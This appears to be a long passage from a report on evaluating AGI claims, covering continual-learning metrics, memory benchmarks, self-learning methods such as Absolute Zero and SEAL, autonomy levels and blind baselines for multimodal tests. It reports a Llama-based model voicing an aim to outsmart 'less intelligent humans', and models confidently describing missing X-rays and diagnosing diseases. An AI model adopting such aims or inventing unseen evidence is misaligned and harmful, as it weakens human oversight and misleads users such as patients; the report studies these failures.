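$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

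- T is the number of tasks.
- R with the subscripts i and j is the accuracy on task j just after the system has learned task i.
- b is the accuracy on a task before any training.

Suppose a system learns to identify birds, then flowers, then insects, with ten possible answers each time, so that guessing gives 10%.

| Stage | Birds | Flowers | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10% | 10% | 10% |
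| After learning birds | 80% | 25% | 15% |
| After learning flowers | 90% | 85% | 30% |
| After learning insects | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The average accuracy comes from the last row: (60 + 75 + 95) ÷ 3, or 76.7%.

Backward transfer is the average difference between the final score on each earlier task and the score just after the system learned it. If scores on two earlier tasks fall from 80 to 60 and from 85 to 75, backward transfer is [(60 − 80) + (75 − 85)] ÷ 2, or −15 points. A large negative number means catastrophic forgetting. In the digit experiment, the network that learned the tasks in sequence had a backward transfer of −40 points after five passes.

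Forward transfer measures how much the earlier tasks helped with a task the system hadn't yet trained on. Here it is [(25 − 10) + (30 − 10)] ÷ 2, or 17.5 points.

Backward transfer can understate a loss. Learning about flowers raised the score on birds to 90%, and learning about insects then cut it by 30 points, but backward transfer counts only the 20-point drop from the original 80%. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) uses average forgetting, which averages the drops from the system's best score on each task. In this example it is [(90 − 60) + (85 − 75)] ÷ 2, or 20 points.

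Forward transfer has more than one definition, so two published figures may not be comparable. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines it as the system's score just after learning a task minus the score of a separate model trained only on that task. If such models scored 80% on flowers and 93% on insects, forward transfer would be 3.5 points instead of 17.5.

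A backward transfer of zero is not an achievement by itself, because a system that never learns anything has nothing to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also tried 20 separate small networks, one for each angle, which forgot nothing but averaged only 56% accuracy after one pass. With a language model, the tester should replace "before any training" with "before the lessons", since the model will already know a good deal about birds.

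### The long-term memory tests in the AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues assign 10 of the AGI Score's 100 points to long-term memory storage and divide them among three kinds of memory.

| Kind of memory | Points | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4 | Learn an invented cipher, then use it when given only its name |
| Meaningful | 3 | Read a new 3,000-word story, then answer questions about its plot and characters |
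| Verbatim | 3 | See 10 to 20 words, then list them with at least 90% precision and recall |

The recall test takes place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. In most of the examples, it comes after "48 hours' worth of experiences". For some habits, such as following a user's preferences about style, it comes after a week's worth. The delay has to include experiences because a frozen model doesn't change while nobody is using it, so two idle days wouldn't test whether it retains what it learned.

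GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three kinds. This follows almost directly from the rules, because the weights are frozen, a new session clears the context, and the tester has turned off external tools, which leaves the system almost nowhere to store the information. Graders may disagree about whether a product's built-in notes about its user count as an external tool. If the notes don't count as one, a chatbot could earn a point for remembering a user's punctuation preference.

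### The argument that workarounds hide a missing ability

People work around this gap by giving the model more text as input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a system's strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another.

Programmers work around a model's lack of long-term memory by putting an entire codebase into the context. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and won't work for jobs that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Another workaround is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and adds the results to the context. In their view, this hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no updated memory of its own experiences. People who mistake these workarounds for real breadth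 may misjudge how close AGI is. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

### The argument that notes count as learning

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* takes the opposite view, that a system can keep learning without any change to the model's weights, as long as its memory improves what it does later. We already judge people this way. A shopkeeper who records in a notebook how each supplier behaved, and gets better terms the next year as a result, has learned from experience, even if they depend on the notebook.

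One objection is that notebooks hold facts better than skills, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle just by reading notes. This matters less for a language model, which can often carry out a procedure as soon as it reads the instructions.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. In the study, 13 AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, each controlled a body on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. Every hour, the software cleared the session and returned the objects to their original places, so only each agent's own files survived. The researchers then gave the agents four goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time.

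The experienced agents generally did better than new ones. When the researchers deleted the notes about a technique, performance fell on the goal that required it, so the skill depended on the notes. Deleting a false belief improved performance. Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had recorded as a fact that a rock on the island could not be placed, and discovered only later that it could.

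This is good evidence that notes can hold skills, but it doesn't answer the objection about scale. Thirty hours on a small island produce far fewer notes than a year in an office, and the agents rarely deleted anything, so their files kept growing.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether the claim is about a model or a whole system. If a company says that its product learns, notes should count, provided they come with the product and work without the user managing them. They shouldn't count towards a claim about the model alone. Experiments can answer the separate question of whether notes still work after months of use.

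### What benchmarks from 2026 found

Many memory benchmarks only test whether a system can recall facts from a long history. *MemoryArena* (2026) notes that memory systems already get nearly perfect scores on such tests, although it is unclear whether they act any better as a result. Newer benchmarks therefore measure how well a system performs later. Gaps remain, and *Harness the Memory* (2026) acknowledges that its main tests never require an agent to forget something on instruction or to rely on notes it wrote in earlier sessions.

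*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on sequences of related problems in six fields, including programming, poker and disease forecasting. In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. A system that remembers what the labels mean needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system learned becomes wrong.

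They run each system both with and without its earlier experience and calculate:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

If a system scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it, its normalised gain is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. This measure separates learning from skill, because a strong system that learns nothing has a gain of zero.

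| Model | Where it kept its experience | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which saves and retrieves memories automatically | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | 6.2% | $15.20 |
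| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the context beats dedicated memory systems. The best result supports this, but on GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full context, and on Gemini, the notepad did slightly better, though within the margin of error.

The full-context systems also had an advantage because nobody cleared their sessions. Clearing them before each problem would have reduced their gain to zero but left the notepad intact. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which method is best for lasting learning. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any systems that update their weights.

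The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses newer models and longer jobs. Each of its 120 tasks has five linked assignments from the same occupation, and a system must pass each one to reach the next. In one task, the system compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes up the faults for customers. The models' weights stay frozen, but the systems can keep notes and reusable procedures throughout the exam.

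The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it had feedback and a second attempt. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%).

The system passed the first assignment in 85.8% of tasks. If it had passed every stage at that rate, it would have completed about 47% of tasks, twice the actual figure. The shortfall may have little to do with forgetting, because the later assignments are harder and have longer checklists, and a single missed item means failure. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the effect of knowledge kept between tasks would take a matched run that resets the system's memory before each task.

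The software around the model, called the harness, made a large difference. Averaged over the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of assignments and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. Better memory could explain the gap, but the harnesses may also differ in other ways.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra's notation carries over

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI, states that the notation GPT-6 Astra invents is thrown away after use and can't build up across tasks. If so, the notation would be a good example of learning that doesn't last.

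ARC Prize found that the model kept notes in a compact shorthand while playing ARC-AGI-3. One short line might give the turn number, the player's position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing. ARC Prize doesn't report whether the notation carried over to another game, or that anyone tested this, so the claim that the notation can't build up is Huxiu's own. The notes may well disappear after each game, but that would be due to how the test is set up and wouldn't show what the model could do with notes it was allowed to keep.

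A tester could let the model keep its notes, clear everything else and have it play the same game again after a lot of other work. A different game would be a less informative test, because the designers deliberately made the games unlike one another.

### A protocol for testing retention

The following procedure works for a system that keeps notes, updates its weights or does both.

1. **Measure the starting point.** Test the system on the skill you plan to teach and on a sample of skills it already has.
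2. **Teach the skill.** Use something invented, such as a new cipher or the procedures of a fictional company, so that the system can't know it from training. Test it immediately, because a system can't forget what it never learned.
3. **Clear the session.** Start a new session in an empty working folder, with no shared history or cache. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures how much reusable instructions help AI agents, has similar rules for its runs without memory. Keep only the memory that belongs to the system you are testing. Then prepare a second copy and reset that memory too.
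4. **Wait.** Fill the delay with other work, including material that the system could confuse with the lesson, such as a second cipher.
5. **Test both copies.** Use new examples of the skill and don't remind the system of the lesson. Retest the old skills as well.

The results might look like this:

| Stage | New skill | Old skills |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 5% | 90% |
| Just after the lesson | 85% | 90% |
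| After the delay, with memory | 65% | 84% |
| After the delay, memory reset | 5% | 90% |

The system gained 80 points from the lesson and kept 60, or 75%. The reset copy scored only 5%, so the 60 points come from memory rather than something like an easier second test. But the system also lost 6 points on its old skills, and the reset copy didn't, so the stored memory probably caused the loss. If the system keeps notes, irrelevant ones may be interfering with its old skills, and deleting them should fix the problem. If it updates its weights, the developer may have to restore an earlier version and lose the new skill too.

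If the new skill has disappeared, the tester should find out which step failed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests checking whether the information is still stored, whether the system found it, whether the system used it and whether using it helped. These checks are much easier with notes, which the tester can read, than with weights.

It is also worth changing one of the taught rules and testing again after another delay. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, and a system that can't replace an outdated rule will become less reliable the longer it is in use.

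The delay before retesting should match how long the skill is claimed to last. A system that still has a skill after two days' worth of work may lose it after a year's worth, as its notes pile up or further training changes its weights. Testing after several increasingly long delays shows how quickly the skill fades.

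## Testing how much of the learning people do

A system can acquire a skill and keep it for months even though people did most of the teaching. "Self-learning" implies that the system taught itself, so anyone judging the claim has to find out how much of the teaching people did.

### What someone has to supply

For a system to learn Portuguese, someone has to choose Portuguese as the goal, find texts and recordings, put the easy ones before the hard ones, mark the system's attempts, adjust the system to do better next time, and decide when its Portuguese is good enough to stop. The table shows who does each of these jobs in five existing methods.

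| Job | Self-supervised pretraining | AlphaZero's self-play | Reinforcement learning with automatic checking | Absolute Zero | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | People | People | People | People |
| Material | People | System | People | System, within three types of puzzle | People, with notes by the system |
| Order of practice | People | System | People | System | People |
| Answers or reward | The text itself | The rules of the game | People's answers, checked by a program | A Python interpreter | People's questions and answers |
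| Changes to the weights | People's algorithm | People's algorithm | People's algorithm | People's algorithm | People's algorithm, partly directed by the system |
| Decision to stop | People | People | People | People | People |

In all five cases, people choose the goal and decide when to stop. How much of the other work they do varies, so the claim that a system "taught itself" may mean only that nobody had to label the data.

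In self-supervised pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, the model reads existing text and predicts each next word, and the training software adjusts the model's weights when a prediction is wrong. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the right answer is already in the text. But people wrote the text, and there is a limited amount of it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that by 2028 developers will be training leading models on all the publicly available text people have written.

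With reinforcement learning that uses automatic checking, people don't have to write worked solutions for the model to copy. Developers supply questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. The model writes its own reasoning, and a program checks only the final answer. Experts still have to produce the questions and answers, which may become impractical on a large scale as models improve.

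### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write its own exercises. The model first acts as a proposer. It writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model then acts as a solver on one of three types of puzzle:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
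- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on hidden examples.

The interpreter marks the answers. The solver earns a reward for being right, and the proposer earns one that depends on how hard the puzzle was:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. It receives nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. The reward is highest for puzzles that the solver can only just solve, since one success in eight gives 0.875 and four in eight give only 0.5. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty.

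They compared the results with those of models trained on examples people had chosen. The scores below are averages over coding and mathematics tests. All the models have about 7 billion weights.

| Starting model | Training method | Examples from people | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 39.8 | 46.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | ORZ | 57,000 | 39.8 | 48.6 | 8.8 |
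| Qwen2.5 | Absolute Zero | 0 | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 40.2 | 44.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |

The 50.4, which Zhao and colleagues emphasise, was the best overall score in the comparison, but it came from a starting model that specialised in programming. Starting from the plain model, Absolute Zero gained less than ORZ did. Its gains in mathematics are still impressive for a model that practised only on its own programming puzzles. Its mathematics score rose by 10.9 points from the plain model and 15.2 from the coding one.

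The zero in the table covers only the examples used at this stage. Both starting models had already trained on a great deal of human writing and code. The method also improved larger coding models more, by 13.2 points with 14 billion weights compared with 5.7 points with 3 billion. That would make sense if much of the improvement came from making better use of what the models had learned in pretraining.

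People also chose which types of puzzle the model could write, and that choice contributed more to its learning than the model's skill at proposing them. When Zhao and colleagues used only the puzzles about predicting outputs, the plain model's final score fell from 46.8 to 43.3, so half of its 7-point gain depended on the other two types. Training the model to propose better puzzles added only 1.4 points over instructing it to write them.

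### SEAL

Zweiger and colleagues' system, SEAL, partly automates changing a model's weights. Given a passage of text, the model writes a "self-edit", usually a list of things that follow from the passage, and software then trains the model on the self-edit. To teach the model to write useful self-edits, the researchers asked each updated version questions about the passage without showing it the passage again, and reinforced the self-edits that worked best.

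| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before learning to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after learning to write better ones | 47.0% |

Writing notes without any special training raised the model's score 6.2 points above its score with the passage alone. Learning to write better notes added another 7.3 points, and this training required questions and answers from people. Once trained, the model could study new passages without them. The benefit may not last, however, because performance on earlier passages gradually declined as the model studied more of them.

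In a second experiment, a small Llama model attempted puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 by choosing how to train itself on each one. It could rotate or flip the example grids to make more practice material, and it could set how fast and how long to train. It solved none of the puzzles without changing its weights. When it made its own training choices, it succeeded 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and 72.5% afterward. With settings designed by people, it succeeded 100% of the time.

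The 72.5% comes from only 40 attempts, five on each of eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. They had also written every tool it could choose from. This is evidence that a model can learn to manage its own training with tools people have written, but not that it could write those tools itself.

### Autonomy as a choice about deployment

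Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability. They describe six levels of autonomy and estimate how capable a system would have to be before each becomes practical.

| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what | Capability that would probably be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A person does everything | None |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
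| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3 | Collaborator | They set goals and share tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does smaller tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

In their view, greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users decide which level to use. Someone may drive a car that could drive itself because they enjoy driving or are taking a driving test. If the definition of AGI required a certain level of autonomy in use, a new law could stop a system from being an AGI even if the system stayed the same.

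These levels concern who directs a task, but the argument also applies to learning. A developer might choose a model's exercises because the model can't choose them itself, or because the developer wants to know what is in them. So even if people did a job during training, that doesn't prove the system needed them to do it.

Morris and colleagues hold that a general system must be able to learn, since nobody can prepare it in advance for every possible use. They also want it to detect when it needs a person's help and request it.

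### The argument that choosing what to learn is part of intelligence

Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, treat autonomy as part of intelligence. They distinguish external intelligence, which belongs to the programmer who solves a problem, from internal intelligence, which belongs to the system. In their view, a general system must adapt by itself to changing circumstances and goals, and act without waiting for instructions. Otherwise, higher scores may reflect only the developers' ingenuity. Chollet makes a similar objection to skill that developers produce by supplying built-in knowledge or training data.

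Another argument comes from research on open-endedness, which aims to build systems that never run out of new things to learn. Zhao and colleagues trace part of this work to the early 2000s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber explored having one program invent questions for another to answer. They argue that a system given only tasks designed by people may eventually learn little from those tasks, particularly if it becomes more capable than the people who design them.

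Both arguments support self-chosen practice better than self-chosen goals. Schoolchildren follow a curriculum written by adults, and nobody thinks this makes them less intelligent. But an accountant who couldn't work out what to read to handle an unfamiliar tax would lack an important ability. Deciding what to learn in order to reach a given goal is plausibly part of general intelligence, but it is much less clear that a system has to choose the goal itself.

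Voss and Jovanović make the same compromise in their own plans. *Concepts is All You Need* calls for mostly autonomous learning, but its proposed approach depends on a "carefully designed curriculum" for the system's basic knowledge. Its roadmap describes some later learning as only "semi-autonomous".

The disagreement with Morris and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. They want to judge a system by what it could do, regardless of what its owner permits. A tester can apply that standard to learning by letting the system choose its own practice in a closed test environment. The result would count as a capability even if the commercial product never has that freedom.

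### Ways to measure independence

The simplest measure is how many times people intervene. The tester records each time someone chooses an exercise, corrects an answer or restarts a run, and notes which job the person was doing. The total can be misleading because typing "continue" 50 times teaches a system nothing, while a single worked solution may teach it the whole skill.

People also intervene unnecessarily, or fail to intervene when they need to. *Defining AI Agents* describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. To check whether an intervention mattered, a tester can restore the system to its state just before the intervention and let it continue alone. Reporting the final score with the number of interventions also helps, because otherwise a system that asks one good question and succeeds could rank below one that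 never asks and fails.

A more informative test withdraws the help. The tester gives identical copies of the system the same amount of practice with different kinds of help, then calculates how much of the improvement remains:

$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{\text{score without the help} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with the help} - \text{starting score}}$$

In this example, with invented numbers, a company says its system taught itself to sort insurance claims. The system scores 20% before it practises.

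| Help from people | Score after practice | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, marked answers and a set order of practice | 80% | 100% |
| Everything except a set order | 78% | 97% |
| Everything except worked examples | 74% | 90% |
| Everything except marked answers | 71% | 85% |
| Only a set order | 32% | 20% |
| None of the three | 29% | 15% |

Withdrawing all three kinds of help together removes 51 of the 60 points gained, while withdrawing them one at a time removes only 2, 6 and 9. The separate losses add up to 17 points, so they understate how much the system depended on the help. Worked examples and marked answers both show the system what a right answer looks like, so it can do without either one as long as it has the other. The company could fairly claim that its system achieved 15% of the gain without these kinds of help, but people still chose the goal, supplied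 the claims, designed the training and decided when to stop.

A tester can also plot the skill gained against the amount of information people supplied. The Absolute Zero results allow a rough comparison of this kind. Starting from the plain Qwen model, scores rose by 7.0 points with no examples, 6.5 with 8,500 and 8.8 with 57,000. By the formula above, Absolute Zero's gain was 80% of the gain from 57,000 examples and 108% of the gain from 8,500. The training methods also differed, so a proper test would vary the number of examples within one method.

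Information from people has no common unit, which is a harder problem. The formula for the proposer's reward fits on one line but influenced every puzzle the model learned to write, and a count of examples would leave it out. Hours of human work are a crude but practical unit. A tester can also divide the hours spent on preparation by the number of skills the system later learns. If developers spend 1,000 hours building a system that then learns 500 skills unaided, they have spent two hours per skill, but if it learns only one skill, they might as well have taught it that skill directly.

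### Google DeepMind's 88%

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress. The much-quoted 88% figure comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October.

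This is strong evidence that agents can write most of the code and still need human help. It also implies that about 12% of changes needed neither kind of help, though that percentage depends on how the work is divided. If agents split easy jobs into many tiny changes, the share needing help would fall below 88% without any system becoming more independent.

The figure gives little indication of how much people helped, because "steer or contribute" could cover anything from a short comment to writing half the code. It also doesn't show how much help the systems needed, since a company may want its engineers to guide changes to important software even when an AI could manage alone. Morris and colleagues draw this distinction between permission and capability.

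A model with frozen weights can write code all day without acquiring a new skill, so the amount of code it writes doesn't measure self-learning. The closest connection is through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called this a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, and describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug new models. In this arrangement, people and AI share the work of changing the system, and the improvement is in the next model rather than the one doing the work.

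### Comparing and overseeing systems that choose their own goals

If one system spends a month learning Portuguese and another spends it learning to design bridges, no single skill test is fair to both. A tester could let them choose what to learn and then ask questions on a wide range of subjects, but the better score might go to whichever system happened to study the subjects that came up. The comparison is much fairer if the tester gives both systems the same goal and lets them choose how to practise, but this doesn't test their choice of goals.

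Letting a system write its own exercises also makes oversight harder, because developers can't inspect them all before training starts, as they can with a fixed set. Zhao and colleagues had to block programs that used certain software packages because those programs might damage the computer running them. They also found worrying reasoning in a version of Absolute Zero built on a Llama model, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". That passage alone doesn't show that the model had a plan, but they concluded that such systems need human oversight even when people don't write their tasks.

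A measure of independence shouldn't discourage that oversight. Testers should count a person's intervention as help only when it does part of the learning, such as halting a run because its score has peaked. Reading the exercises and halting a run because it looks dangerous teaches the system nothing. If testers counted that as help, developers could make their systems look more independent just by watching them less.

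## Testing whether a system uses several kinds of input

Definitions of AGI leave out multimodality more often than any other criterion, so a tester has to decide which kinds of input matter before testing whether a system uses them.

### Which modalities a general system needs

Hendrycks and colleagues require sight and hearing but leave out touch and movement, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or muscles. This is a good reason to ignore a robot's grip strength but a weaker one to ignore touch, since recognising a key by feel takes interpretation, as recognising it by sight does. The choice to include hearing but not touch seems to rest more on practical grounds than on principle.

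Morris and colleagues don't require physical ability, although they think it makes a system more general. They allow that a system may need a body to learn some of what it must know for non-physical tasks. If so, a system without a body should do badly on those tasks, so testers wouldn't need to make a body a separate requirement.

Yann LeCun is stricter. He thinks language models do well with text, which consists of separate symbols, but badly with continuous, noisy data such as video, and that a system with that weakness isn't general. A common reply is that deafblind people are generally intelligent. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, earned a university degree and wrote several books.

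The reply works against anyone who says general intelligence requires sight or hearing, but it is weaker against LeCun, because deafblind people still learn through touch, smell and movement, which all supply continuous, noisy data. A generally intelligent person who had only ever received text would be a better counterexample, but no such person exists.

Some researchers think vision could be a route to AGI. *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that grew out of a computer vision workshop, points out that advanced eyes appeared about half a billion years ago and human language only very recently. It suggests that vision may therefore be a foundation of intelligence and not just one of its inputs.

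The contributors favour different approaches. Robert Geirhos expects progress from large models that generate video. Google's Veo 3, for example, can pick out the objects in a scene and solve some mazes, although nobody trained it for those tasks. Yuki Asano wants systems that learn continuously from what they see, without labels, and acquire language later.

These arguments are about how to build a general system, and a way to build AGI isn't necessarily a requirement for it. The white paper acknowledges that GPT-3 developed broad abilities without pictures or sound.

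A tester can avoid much of this dispute by stating which modalities a claim covers. A company that calls its system general at office work has to show that the system can read charts and follow meetings. If the claim covers all human work, the system also has to handle physical objects.

### How a model takes in pictures and sound

Many multimodal models contain an encoder, a smaller network that converts a picture into lists of numbers, which the main network processes together with the text. The encoder can be tiny in comparison. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has about 2.8 trillion weights, and its vision encoder has 401 million, or about one for every 7,000 in the whole model.

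Developers can attach an encoder to a finished language model, or train one network on text and pictures together. Moonshot took the second approach with an earlier model, training it on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

The other design is a chain of separate models. In a simple voice assistant, one model transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads it aloud. The language model never receives the sound, so it can't respond to anything the transcript leaves out, such as a sarcastic tone or a smoke alarm in the background.

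With either design, a system can accept a file without using much of it. A program that accepts videos might pass only the subtitles to the model. *Kimi K3* reports a score of 90.0% on Video-MME, a test with questions about videos. The model also received subtitles, so the score alone doesn't show how many answers depended on the pictures.

Training may even encourage a model to ignore pictures. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MIRAGE* that a model may learn to rely on the wording of the question when that is easier than using the picture, because developers often start from a strong language model and reward it for right answers. They present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't examine what happens inside the models.

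### The blind baseline

A blind baseline is a model's score on questions about pictures when the tester withholds the pictures. A model asked for the colour of the banana in a photo will usually be right if it says "yellow", even without seeing the photo. According to *MMGist* (2026), models succeed this way mainly because the wording of the question or its options can give away the answer, or because the question only tests general knowledge.

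Researchers have known for years that models can answer some multimodal test questions without seeing the pictures. MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions with pictures, became a standard test of multimodal ability. In 2024, the MMStar study showed that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures, as *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) recounts. MMMU-Pro, a harder version, then left out the questions that text-only models could answer.

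That solution didn't last. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro without the pictures, and it answered 829 correctly, or 47.9%. Random guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Newer models contain more knowledge, and some of these public questions have probably entered their training data. In one check, models scored significantly higher on a test when the instructions merely mentioned its name.

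To measure how much a model gains from the pictures, a tester can calculate:

$$\text{gain from images} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{blind}}}{100 - A_{\text{blind}}}$$

Here A is the percentage of correct answers with or without the images. The result is 0% if the images make no difference and 100% if they lead to a perfect score. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro with the images, so its gain was (76.0 − 47.9) ÷ (100 − 47.9), or 54%.

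| Model | Test | With images | Blind | Points added | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | HumanVQA | 88.4% | 54.3% | 34.1 | 75% |

On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest without the images and gained the least from seeing them. GPT-6 Luna's result isn't comparable with the others because it comes from *HumanVQA* (2026), which uses different questions. The models in that study scored between 57% and 94% with the images and between 49% and 60% without them. The model that scored 57% with the images therefore gained at most 8 points from them.

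The formula gives a net figure. A picture can mislead a model into missing a question it would otherwise have answered correctly, so a gain of 54% may combine a larger gain on some questions with losses on others. The tester can check for such losses by comparing the two runs question by question.

Asadi and colleagues use a different measure, the mirage score, which is the blind score divided by the score with images. GPT-5.1's mirage score on MMMU-Pro is 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or 63%. They report averages of 70–80% for four leading models across six tests. A model that could have guessed that the banana was yellow may still have looked at it, so these averages don't show how often the models ignored the pictures. Asadi and colleagues accept that models do use images.

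They also write that in every case, the blind score was larger than the number of points the images added. The problem is serious, but it is less uniform than that, because their own counts include exceptions for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, a test with microscope images, the model got 32% right blind, and the images added about 37 points. On the medical test MedXpertQA-MM, it got 37.9% right blind, and the images added 39.9 points.

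### Descriptions of pictures nobody sent

A model asked about a missing picture should point out that the picture is missing. To test this, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With additional instructions of the kind that testers often use, most did so 90–100% of the time.

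Some of the invented details were very specific, such as the number on a car's licence plate. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, it reported diseases more often than healthy results, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and skin cancer. If a patient's photo failed to upload, a system like this might still diagnose melanoma.

A developer can reduce the risk with software that compares a model's answers with and without the image. Asadi and colleagues report that such a protocol eliminated invented images in a system for heart scans without reducing its accuracy. The protocol improves the system as a whole, but the models inside it still have the weakness.

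The researchers trained a small text-only model with 3 billion weights on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, the model beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This is strong evidence against the test but weak evidence that a computer can diagnose patients without X-rays. The small model was trained on a public set of more than half a million questions, so it could learn patterns in how people or software had written them. Radiologists have no reason to know those patterns, which wouldn't help them diagnose a real patient.

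### What can distort a blind score

A tester who removes the pictures should leave the wording of the questions unchanged. Many researchers instead tell the model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this lowered GPT-5.1's scores on all three tests they tried. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, the model did better in 23 when nobody mentioned the missing picture, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They think the model uses more of the hidden patterns in a test when it behaves as if the picture were there. Another possibility is that a model reasons less thoroughly when told to guess. In both cases, telling the model that the picture is missing makes a test look more dependent on its pictures than it is.

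Some models require a picture with every question. *HumanVQA* gave those models a plain grey image, which is a reasonable substitute, though a model might detect that it is blank.

Multiple-choice questions need particular care because a model can sometimes answer them correctly without the images. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a task about volume with five options, where guessing would score 20%. Gemma4-31B, a Google model, scored 100% without the images when the layout of the options was fixed. Withholding the images barely changed the scores on three of the other tasks but lowered them by up to 60 points on others, a difference that an average over all the tasks would have hidden.

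*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which evaluates models in Polish, also tests them with the picture and the answer options but without the question. A model that still chooses the right option is probably relying on the options.

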